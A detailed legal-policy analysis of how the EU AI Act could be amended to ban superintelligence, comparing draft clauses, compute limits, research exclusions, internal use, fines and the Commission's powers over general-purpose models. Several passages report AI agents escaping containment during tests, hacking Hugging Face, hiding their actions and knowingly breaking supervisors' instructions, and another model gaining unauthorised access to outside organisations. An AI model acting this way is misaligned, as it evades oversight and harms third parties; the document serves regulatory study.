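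Legislators could lower the limit regularly, and the Commission can already adjust the threshold for systemic risk. However, each reduction would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities. Training also accounts for only part of a system's capability. A developer can let a finished model spend longer on each problem, or have many copies work together, and neither adds to the training total.

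The limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is well below the model in the example because it is meant to stop the advance of dangerous capabilities while people keep their current AI applications. Scher and colleagues do not claim that everything above the limit is superintelligent. Their restrictions on algorithm research would slow the rate at which the limit becomes less effective. A low limit makes sense as part of a general halt, but its supporters have to justify stopping a great deal of AI that nobody considers superintelligent.

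S. 2938 uses compute for a more modest purpose, to select the systems that deserve a closer look, and a rough measure is good enough for that. Its threshold of 10^26 operations determines which systems count as "advanced", and the bill defines superintelligence separately. The text on Congress.wiki provides for a testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control. The programme would also draw up options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

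An authority could fairly easily observe whether a compute limit was eroding by running the same tests on new models below the limit and older models above it. Once the new models did as well as the older ones, the limit would no longer separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones.

### Precursor capabilities

A ban on precursors would apply to abilities that developers may reach on the way to superintelligence. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, argues for this approach. It objects to proposals that define the forbidden AI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because such a rule takes effect only when it is too late to enforce. It recommends clear thresholds for earlier steps, modeled on nuclear treaties, and liability that does not depend on intent.

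This objection applies only partly to the two bills. Both define superintelligence by what a system "can" do or is capable of, so prosecutors would not have to wait for a catastrophe. They would still need to prove the capability, and the most convincing proof that a system could defeat the police would be that it had done so, although precursors make the case easier to prove.

The essay also warns that a ban modeled on the AI Act, with civil fines imposed after the event, would let companies comply with the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. This is a fair criticism of fines as a deterrent, but Article 5 can apply before harm occurs, as the sexual deepfake ban shows.

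Automated AI research is the precursor that drafters worry about most, and both bills include it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that once AI systems can do AI research, a developer could run vastly more of them than there are leading human researchers. These systems could improve algorithms and training methods without waiting for new chip factories, so progress might become much faster than society could prepare for. It is uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating, because improvements may become harder to find.

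A clause on this precursor could borrow its main condition from the UK draft:

> **Illustration C.** No person may develop, place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that can carry out a substantial part of AI research and development without a person approving each material stage.

Such wording can be tested against an assessment of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published in November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reason reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

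Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The company meets that threshold if it observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The US bill would apply to Anthropic's models if they have "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Doubling the pace might or might not count as "greatly". Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, points out that "automate" has no such qualification, and that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, their bill would outlaw systems that frontier companies already have. Anthropic could reply that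 its filing was about capabilities it expects in future models, not ones its current models have.

The UK draft would probably lead to a different result. It covers AI that acts with "material autonomy", which requires that the system determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory where AI did most of the work at twice the old speed could stay within the law as long as its engineers approved each stage beforehand.

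That condition is open to abuse. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines precursor skills, but not when it defines material autonomy. An engineer who approved two hundred experiments a day without reading them might therefore keep the operation legal. Illustration C has the same weakness. Legislators could fix this by requiring informed approval, although inspectors would then have to judge how carefully people had read what they signed.

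The draft is also stricter in that it defines an accelerant as an *objective*, so a company that deliberately worked towards autonomous AI research could commit an offence years before it succeeded. Prosecutors could use the company's internal plans and budgets as evidence, and these are easier to interpret than a model's abilities.

Evidence about the abilities themselves may be harder to get. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. An authority enforcing a precursor ban would need to see such material, and outsiders might not be able to check the authority's conclusions.

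A precursor ban can be too broad or too narrow. It is too broad if it covers products in everyday use, because legislators have then banned current AI under another name. The US wording may already do this. Supporters may reply that this is intended, because they want to stop the race where it is now. They would then have to defend a ban on existing systems, with all its drawbacks, and could not rely on the dangers of superintelligence alone. The ban is too narrow if companies can comply with its wording while the pace of research keeps rising. An authority could detect this by tracking the speed of progress at each company, as METR did at Anthropic.

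### A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards

The sexual deepfake ban suggests a fourth form, which combines a capability with a lack of adequate safeguards. To use this pattern, legislators would replace the forbidden image with a dangerous act. Breaking into computers without authorisation is a good candidate, because an investigator can recognise it and most legal systems already forbid it:

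> **Illustration D.** No person may develop, place on the market, put into service or use an AI system if its training, architecture or capabilities make it reasonably foreseeable and reproducible that the system will, without human instruction, evade its provider's control or gain unauthorised access to other computer systems. This prohibition does not apply if reasonable and adequate safeguards reliably prevent the system from doing either.

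This clause is the easiest to fit into Article 5. It uses wording that the Parliament and the Council have already accepted, and it is relatively easy to defend as proportionate because developers may keep improving their models as long as they control them. It would also apply to dangerous systems long before anyone built a superintelligence. An authority could apply it without comparing systems with humans or having a theory about how much compute is too much.

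The Hugging Face incident shows why such a clause might be useful and how hard it would be to apply. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Unauthorised access by an AI system is therefore foreseeable. An authority would still have to show that the behaviour of OpenAI's model was reproducible, and OpenAI could argue that it had since corrected the fault.

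The campaigners' main objection is to the exception for safeguards, which would let a company legally build a superintelligence if it persuaded the authority that its safeguards were adequate. Stuart Russell might accept such an exception in principle, given his reading of the superintelligence statement, but this one includes neither of the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban.

Under the UK draft, by contrast, a court considering whether a developer was reckless must disregard precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence once it exists. Only precautions meant to prevent its development count. ControlAI regards superintelligence as uncontrollable, so in its view no safeguard would be adequate.

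The pattern also works less well when a single failure can do irreversible damage. A provider can repair a faulty image filter after the first complaint, but a developer might get no second chance with a superintelligence. The success of safeguards on every earlier model would be weak evidence that they would work on the next one, because a more capable system might get around them in a way its developers had not foreseen.

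The clearest sign of failure would be a system that passed its safety assessment and then did the forbidden thing in ordinary use. With today's systems, an authority could learn from such a case and raise the standard. Repeated cases would suggest that the assessments were unreliable and that nobody should depend on them for more powerful systems.

### The four clauses applied to three systems

Three cases make the differences easier to see. The first is a current frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models on sale in late 2026, which its developer also uses in AI research. The second is a narrow scientific system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist and can do nothing else. The third is a hypothetical superintelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

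| Illustrative clause | Current frontier model | Narrow scientific system | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: better than experts at nearly all tasks | Probably legal while people do better at a substantial share of tasks | Legal | Forbidden, but only provable after its development |
| B: more than 10^27 training operations | Depends on the training run; the model in the example is legal | Legal unless its training run was enormous | Forbidden only if its training exceeded the limit |
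| C: AI research without approval of each stage | Depends on how much it can do without approval | Legal | Forbidden, and probably its immediate predecessors too |
| D: dangerous capability without safeguards | Depends on its safeguards and on whether the fault is reproducible | Legal | Legal if its safeguards are adequate |

The protein system would be allowed under all four clauses, which supports the campaigners' claim that a ban could leave useful scientific AI alone. Casar makes a similar promise about his own bill, and Roll Call reports that he does not want to pause all AI systems and hopes for "medical breakthroughs". But the bill's wording could cover a system that helps chemists or biologists design new molecules, because the same system may also help somebody design a chemical or biological weapon, which is one of the six precursor traits. A court might read the trait narrowly,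 but relying on that would be a considerable risk for a university.

The UK draft might similarly ban a narrow system that designs computer chips autonomously, because it counts the design of specialised AI hardware as AI research and development. Illustration C does not define "AI research and development", so it might or might not ban such a system.

The illustrations do less well in the superintelligence column. Illustration A fits superintelligence exactly but can be enforced only late. Illustration C would probably stop a developer earlier, unless the developer reached superintelligence with human researchers in charge at every stage. Illustration B would not cover an efficiently trained system, and D would permit a superintelligence whose safeguards satisfied the authority.

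Legislators could combine the clauses to cover some of these gaps. They might require developers to report any training run above a certain size, have the model tested for precursor capabilities during training, and forbid further training if it showed one without adequate safeguards. The compute threshold could then be low, because exceeding it would lead to an inspection, not a penalty. Like the existing entries in Article 5, the ban would depend on several conditions at once, so it would be easier to defend as "closely tailored" than a list of six traits, any one of which makes a system illegal. But a developer could escape the ban by avoiding any single condition, for example by keeping the training run just below the size that must be reported.

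## Applying a ban to training and internal use

Even if legislators agreed on a definition of superintelligence and added it to Article 5, training a superintelligent system would remain legal, because the prohibitions apply only within the scope that Article 2 sets for the whole Act.

If everybody agreed which AI systems are superintelligent, an eleventh entry modelled on the existing ones would forbid anyone to market such a system, put it into service or use it, but would not mention training. Adding the word "develop" would not be enough, because Article 2 would still exclude most development from the Act. A court might try to give the new word some effect, but a developer would have a good defence, especially as the Commission wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly.

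### The two research exclusions

Article 2(8), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Recital 25 applies the exclusion to "product-oriented" research too, so it protects companies preparing a commercial launch as well as universities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission sees the exclusion as a natural result of the Act's focus on the market.

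*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) is the most detailed legal analysis of how the Act applies to work inside AI companies. Pistillo divides development into planning and experiments, pre-training (which produces the basic model) and post-training (which improves it and adds safety training). He considers it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers all of these stages. But Article 2(8) does not distinguish between them, and a large training run is development in the ordinary sense.

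The Act applies to testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a safety exercise, so OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test that went wrong. An authority could answer that the agents were acting on real computers. The definition seems to be written for planned trials and fits an escape poorly.

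Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and this exclusion continues to apply after a system goes into service. Pistillo reads it narrowly, so that a system does not qualify if it also serves another purpose or was built for product-oriented research. The exclusion would therefore probably not cover a superintelligence that a company used to design its next commercial model.

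The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which treats scientific research more leniently than product development. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year. By analogy, the AI Act's research exclusion would cover small models that researchers train to study a fault such as deception, but not work to make a company's products more capable.

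He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. CERN's particle collider is very large but purely scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts some privately funded and applied work as scientific research. A public laboratory that built a superintelligence only to study physics could therefore have a serious claim to the exclusion. The wording may also contain a loophole because it refers to AI systems *or* models. A developer might argue that a purely scientific system is exempt even if it runs on a general-purpose model.

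### Military and national security projects

Article 2(3) exempts an AI system from the Act if companies or governments supply or use it only for the armed forces, defence or national security. It makes no difference whether an army or a private contractor does the work.

The Act's national security exemption covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the Commission's example of a company that must comply with the Act because it sells a remote biometric identification system for several purposes, including law enforcement and national security. Similarly, an AI developer could not exempt its commercial chatbot by also selling it to a defence ministry. But a ban with the same exemption would not cover a superintelligence built and used only for that ministry, however dangerous it was.

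Legislators could close only part of this gap. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and an amendment to the AI Act cannot change a treaty. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), however, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The case concerned duties that states had imposed on private telecoms and internet companies. Legislators might therefore be able to narrow the Act's exclusion for private developers, but they probably could not forbid a member state's own military project.

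### Territorial reach

Article 2(1) brings companies within the Act in three main ways:

- A provider based anywhere in the world places a system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU.
- A deployer is established or located in the EU.
- A provider or deployer is outside the EU, but somebody uses its system's output in the EU.

None of these depends on where the developer trained the system. The Act covers a company that trains a system in California and sells it in Germany, but training in Germany does not by itself bring a company within the Act.

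The rule on output has the most uncertain reach. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators wanted, among other things, to stop organisations from sending data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results. But the wording is so broad that a single piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in the EU could bring its provider within the Act.

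The Commission has since said in its transparency guidelines that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU should not be enough on its own. The guidelines cover labelling, not Article 5, and Slaughter and May find it unclear what a provider must do to benefit from them. Other guidance suggests that forbidding EU use in the terms and conditions may not be enough.

### Does internal use count?

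AI companies often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a METR report from May 2026, which found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

Internal systems can also be riskier than the versions on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies may remove safeguards for their own staff and let a system change code or start training runs. A ban that ignored internal use would therefore not cover a superintelligence at an important stage.

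The AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, but there is a strong argument that the Act covers it. Supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service, and the Commission takes this to include the provider's own use, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. A company that uses its own system under its own authority also fits the definition of a deployer, and Article 5 forbids use as well as supply. Pistillo adds that the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external systems.

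He also considers a more ambitious argument, that internal use counts as placing a system on the market because a business makes it available for commercial purposes. He doubts that this fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market". This reading would also leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

The arguments against coverage start from the Act's focus on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum has found an inconsistency in the Commission's guidelines, which count "in-house development or deployment" as putting into service, although Article 2(8) excludes development before that point. A developer could use this to challenge the guidelines, which do not bind courts. It could also argue that its engineers are still testing the system, or that the system has no "intended purpose" because the company has not yet written instructions or technical documentation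 for it.

The objection is stronger for general-purpose models. Article 2(1) covers their providers only when they place a model on the market, and Recital 97 excludes some purely internal uses. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) reports that the Commission nevertheless counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model also counts once the provider builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service.

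Pistillo calls the question open but finds that the exclusions "hardly support" leaving out all internal use. That seems right, and the case against a blanket exclusion is stronger for Article 5 than for the rules on models. Like the existing entries, the hypothetical ban concerns systems, so a company could not escape it by showing that the underlying model had never reached the market. If legislators wrote the ban for models, they would bring the dispute over internal use into Article 5.

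The start of internal use would still be hard to identify. Kwon and Casper observe that a system may move gradually from experiments to everyday work, with no single moment of deployment. For example, Anthropic let its staff use several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training. Under the most natural reading of the Act, further training would remain exempt but employees' ordinary work with a snapshot would not, even if both happened on the same day.

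### Four cases

The table shows how the imagined ban would apply to four superintelligences if internal use counts as "putting into service" and no military or scientific exclusion applies.

| Case | Does the ban apply? | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the US and never offered in the EU | No, unless someone uses its output in the EU | First relevant use of the output in the EU |
| Trained in the US and used internally by EU staff | Probably | When EU staff first get access for ordinary work |
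| Trained in a French data centre and used only internally | Probably, if the use takes place in the EU | First internal use after development |
| Sold to EU customers | Yes | First offer on the EU market, or earlier internal use in the EU |

If a Californian company uses the system only at its American offices, the ban does not apply to the training or to that use, even if the company publicizes it. If the company then has the system write software and sells the software in Europe, the rule on output may apply. The sale is planned, so the company could not call the European use incidental. A medicine designed by the system would be a harder case, because a court might not regard a pill as the output of an AI system.

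This partly answers the worry that a company could evade a ban on sales by selling only what a superintelligence produces. But the company could avoid the ban by keeping the output out of Europe too, and a loss of control in California could still harm Europeans.

In the second case, the American company gives engineers in Dublin access to the system. The company has probably put the system into service for its own use in the EU, and the engineers' work is a forbidden use. The company could respond by ending Dublin's access and continuing in California. If it still sent the system's research results to the Dublin office for use there, the rule on output might apply, as in an example from Pistillo.

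The third case is the worst for supporters of the ban, because the entire training run takes place on EU territory and is still legal. The superintelligence therefore exists before the ban applies, wherever the company's staff work. If they work in Paris, the ban probably applies once they start using the system for its intended purpose. If they work in California and connect to the French servers remotely, it is unclear whether this is "own use in the Union", because, as Pistillo notes, nobody yet knows how authorities will interpret those words.

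In the fourth case, the provider breaks the ban when it first makes the system available in the EU, but by then it may have used the system for months at its American offices.

### The articles that would have to change

To forbid training itself, legislators would have to amend several parts of the Act together.

| Provision | Problem | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | The forbidden acts do not include development | Forbid training or otherwise developing a superintelligence |
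| Article 2(8) | Excludes development before release | Make an exception for the new prohibition |
| Article 2(6) | Excludes purely scientific systems and models | Make the same exception |
| Article 2(1) | Does not cover a company merely because it develops AI in the EU | Add anyone who develops a superintelligence in the EU |
| Article 3 | Developers become providers only on release or use | Define a developer and the start of development |
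| Articles 75 to 75c and 99 | Powers and penalties apply to existing categories of operator | Extend them to developers and training sites |

Recital 25 would also need rewriting, since it explains why the Act exempts research. To define when development starts, legislators could borrow from the Commission's guidelines on AI models, which Freshfields reports treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its first large pre-training run.

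With these changes, the ban would apply only from the first day of the French training run. To intervene earlier, an authority would have to know about the plan, so legislators would need to require developers to report large training runs in advance or get permission for them. They would also need to define the forbidden runs by something measurable beforehand, such as computing power.

The changes would also make the ban harder to defend in court, because a ban on development has a weaker link to the internal market than a ban on sales. They would barely affect the first two cases. The EU could declare that its ban applied to American training runs, but it would have to enforce it through the company's European business.

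### Supervision and inspection

Under the imagined ban, the AI Office would supervise most frontier developers, because they build their systems on their own models. Some products and public-sector uses are exceptions. The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If a German bank used an unrelated company's superintelligence, a German authority would supervise the bank.

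National supervision of the prohibitions can be fragmented. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an Irish bill that divides their enforcement among the central bank, the workplace regulator, the media regulator and the data protection authority, with a new national AI office to coordinate them. These bodies know their own sectors, but none was set up to judge whether an AI system could escape human control.

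An amending law, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, widened the AI Office's powers in July 2026. The Office's officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to preserve data, give them access to an AI system and explain how it works. If a company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must apply for it.

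In the French case, the Office could use these powers to investigate a breach of the imagined ban only after somebody had put the system into service, because the Act does not cover the system before then. The right to enter premises also ends at the EU's borders. The Office could demand information from a laboratory in California but could not send inspectors there without American cooperation.

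A regulator would also need to know which systems to investigate, and an internal system may attract none of the attention that users, journalists and competitors give to a product on sale. Kwon and Casper describe how this leaves regulators in a circle, because they need information to establish that a system falls within the law but often cannot demand that information until they have established it. A leak or an accident could alert them, but possibly too late.

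The procedure can also be slow. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office must also send the company its preliminary findings before making a formal finding. These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but a superintelligence could be helping to build its successor while they are under way.

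There is almost no enforcement record. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced action under Article 5. Slaughter and May note that the Act's broader enforcement framework took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December no authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal finding of a breach of Article 5. The AI Office must publish such findings, so any case it had completed should be public, but an investigation may be under way in private. Four months is also a short time to complete a case under that framework. The lack of announced cases therefore does not show that companies are complying or that the authorities are unwilling to act.

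### Fines for an irreversible harm

The maximum fine for violating Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is 7% for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion.

The *lower* of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized firms, which Jarovsky notes include start-ups. A firm normally belongs to this group if it has fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million, unless a larger company owns too much of it. A laboratory with a hundred researchers, billions from investors and €2 million in sales could therefore be fined at most €140,000. If it had no sales, the maximum would be zero. The rule protects small businesses from ruin, but a superintelligence ban would need an exception to it.

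Large companies might also find a fine worth risking. If the company with €20 billion in turnover expects a 50% chance of paying the maximum, its expected cost is €700 million. The fine alone will not deter it if it expects to earn more than that from the system, and the leading developers presumably expect superintelligence to be worth far more.

Besides fining a company, the AI Office can order it to comply and impose further payments for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For the same company, that is about €2.7 million a day. The Office also has the corrective powers in the EU's general law on product safety checks, which include withdrawing a product, destroying it or making it inoperable. Such an order could remove the profit that made the breach attractive.

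All of these measures depend on the company still controlling the system and the authority acting in time. They suit a prohibited emotion detector, which an employer can switch off while a court decides who is liable. A superintelligence might cause irreversible harm before the authority had even opened an investigation. The threat of a fine could still prevent that harm by deterring companies from starting development, but the ban would fail if even one company misjudged the risk.

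Inspections during development would let an authority intervene earlier. Kwon and Casper compare AI with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. An inspector at an AI company might watch the size of a training run, test the model at intervals and check what access it has to other computers. Inspections would also help with systems that change constantly, because a company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools many times between written reports without any single change seeming large enough to report.

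California and New York have taken a smaller step. Kwon and Casper explain that both states' laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. New York also requires developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Regulators will at least know whom to ask, but they receive summaries instead of the underlying test results. Neither law gives them an independent way to check what the companies write.

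Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show that a training run was safe enough before starting it, much as a drug company submits its plans for a trial before testing a medicine on people. An unlicensed run above a set size would be illegal in itself, so the authority would not have to prove that the result was a superintelligence. Slaughter and May suggest that independent testing before release could have more force than the Act's present approach, which mostly leaves testing to providers. For a ban on development, independent testing would have to start during training.

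Licensing also has drawbacks. An authority that lacked expertise might approve a dangerous project or delay a harmless one for months, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than universities. The campaigners might also object that a licence permits what they want to forbid. Legislators could respond by ruling out licences for superintelligence until the conditions in the campaigners' statement were met, and using the procedure only to separate ordinary projects from forbidden ones. Even then, a company that expected a refusal in France could move its training run to a country without such a rule.

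## The powers over general-purpose models as an alternative

A ban on development would need advance notice of training runs, access to test results and a way to stop a dangerous project. The AI Act already provides some of this in its chapter on general-purpose models. Unlike the prohibitions in Article 5, the strictest duties in this chapter depend on what a model can do, whatever its provider sells it for. But the chapter does not forbid any model in advance. A company may build and sell the most capable model in the world as long as it manages the risks, and the Commission can intervene if it does not.

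### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To decide, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, the tools it can use and the number of its business users in the EU.

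The power to designate lets the Commission add a model that reached dangerous abilities with unusually little training compute. A ban based on compute alone, like Illustration B, has no way to add such a model.

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

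The class has no separate category for superintelligence. The test compares models with one another, whereas superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, and the Act has no higher tier with stricter rules. The model behind a popular chatbot and a system that outperformed every scientist would come under the same four duties.

### The duties in Article 55

The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

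- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against attack.

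The second duty is the most important one for superintelligence because, unlike any of the prohibitions in Article 5, it mentions development. However, the article containing this duty sets no maximum level of risk. It requires providers to reduce the risks but does not specify what they must do if they cannot reduce them enough.

### The Code of Practice and the decision not to proceed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55, while other providers must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

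Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI systems among the possible causes. Several of these resemble the precursors in the British and American bills.

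For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. It also decides in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it, as necessary, and then repeat the assessment before proceeding.

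This is the closest thing in EU regulation to a conditional ban on developing a dangerous model, and it resembles Stuart Russell's reading of the superintelligence statement. But under the code, the company writes the criteria and applies them to its own product. It can proceed without a scientific consensus or public support, and if it fears falling behind its competitors, it has a reason to write lenient criteria. The AI Office can challenge the criteria because signatories must send it their safety framework and a report on each model.

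DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by the Commission's digital department, explains that the code also requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people given these responsibilities must also get enough money, staff, information and computing power. This makes it harder for a company to release a risky model without anyone approving the risk, though they all answer to the same management.

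### From a request for information to a recall

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It alone has this power, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Act provides for three steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
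3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures. It can tell the provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no separate test for a restriction or recall, beyond requiring that any measure be necessary and appropriate. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

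The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request to take these measures. The main limitation of restriction, withdrawal and recall is that they govern only a model's availability on the market. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could still keep it, use it in California and train a successor. Recall would also achieve little if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, because copies would remain on other people's computers.

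Mitigation measures could go further. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. A pause in training might also count as mitigation, since the wording doesn't exclude it. But the Commission would need an evaluation to support such a request, and the developer would probably contest it. Pandit also points out that a company can say it has shut down the model and is now using another.

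Whether these powers apply before release is disputed. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention release, so the answer depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models.

### Lower fines, except for small laboratories

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion for a breach of Article 5. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld or falsified information, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested.

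Small companies face a higher maximum fine under the rules on general-purpose models than for a prohibited practice. The rule that gives small and medium-sized firms the lower of two maximums applies to Article 5 but not to Article 101. A laboratory with €2 million in sales could therefore be fined up to €15 million under the rules on models, but at most €140,000 for a prohibited practice. If legislators simply moved superintelligence into Article 5, they would lower the maximum fine for a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue.

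### How the Commission has used the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn about models that the public never sees.

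Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

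A further round of questions followed in October, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the two companies had voluntarily disclosed documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked for more details, including about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

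The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. It has used only the first of the three steps. Nobody knows yet how it would justify a recall or whether a court would uphold one.

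One incident suggests that the duty to report does not always work. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The Commission could not yet impose fines in May, so the incident is weak evidence of how companies behave now that it can.

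The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. Thirty-six people can send questionnaires and read the answers, but independently testing several companies' models, which may each change every few weeks, is a much larger job.

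### Conditional restriction and an outright ban

The table compares these powers with a hypothetical Article 5 ban on developing superintelligence, assuming that legislators have also removed the exemption for development before release.

| | Powers over general-purpose models | Ban on development |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advanced capabilities bring duties; a restriction needs a reason specific to the model | The project or system meets the definition |
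| Timing | Duties start with pre-training, on the Commission's reading; orders normally come later | From the start of development |
| Burden of proof | The provider documents how it manages risk; the Commission must justify an order | The authority proves that the definition applies |
| Reversibility | The Commission can lift an order | Legislators must change the law, unless the ban contains conditions for ending |
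| Who decides | The provider, then the Commission | The Parliament and the Council, then authorities and courts |

The existing powers have the advantage that the Commission can use them without defining superintelligence. It can act against a model for deceiving its testers or breaking into other computers without first settling whether the model outperforms humans at nearly all tasks. A ban would leave less room for argument once a model met its definition, because the developer could not avoid the ban by promising better safeguards.

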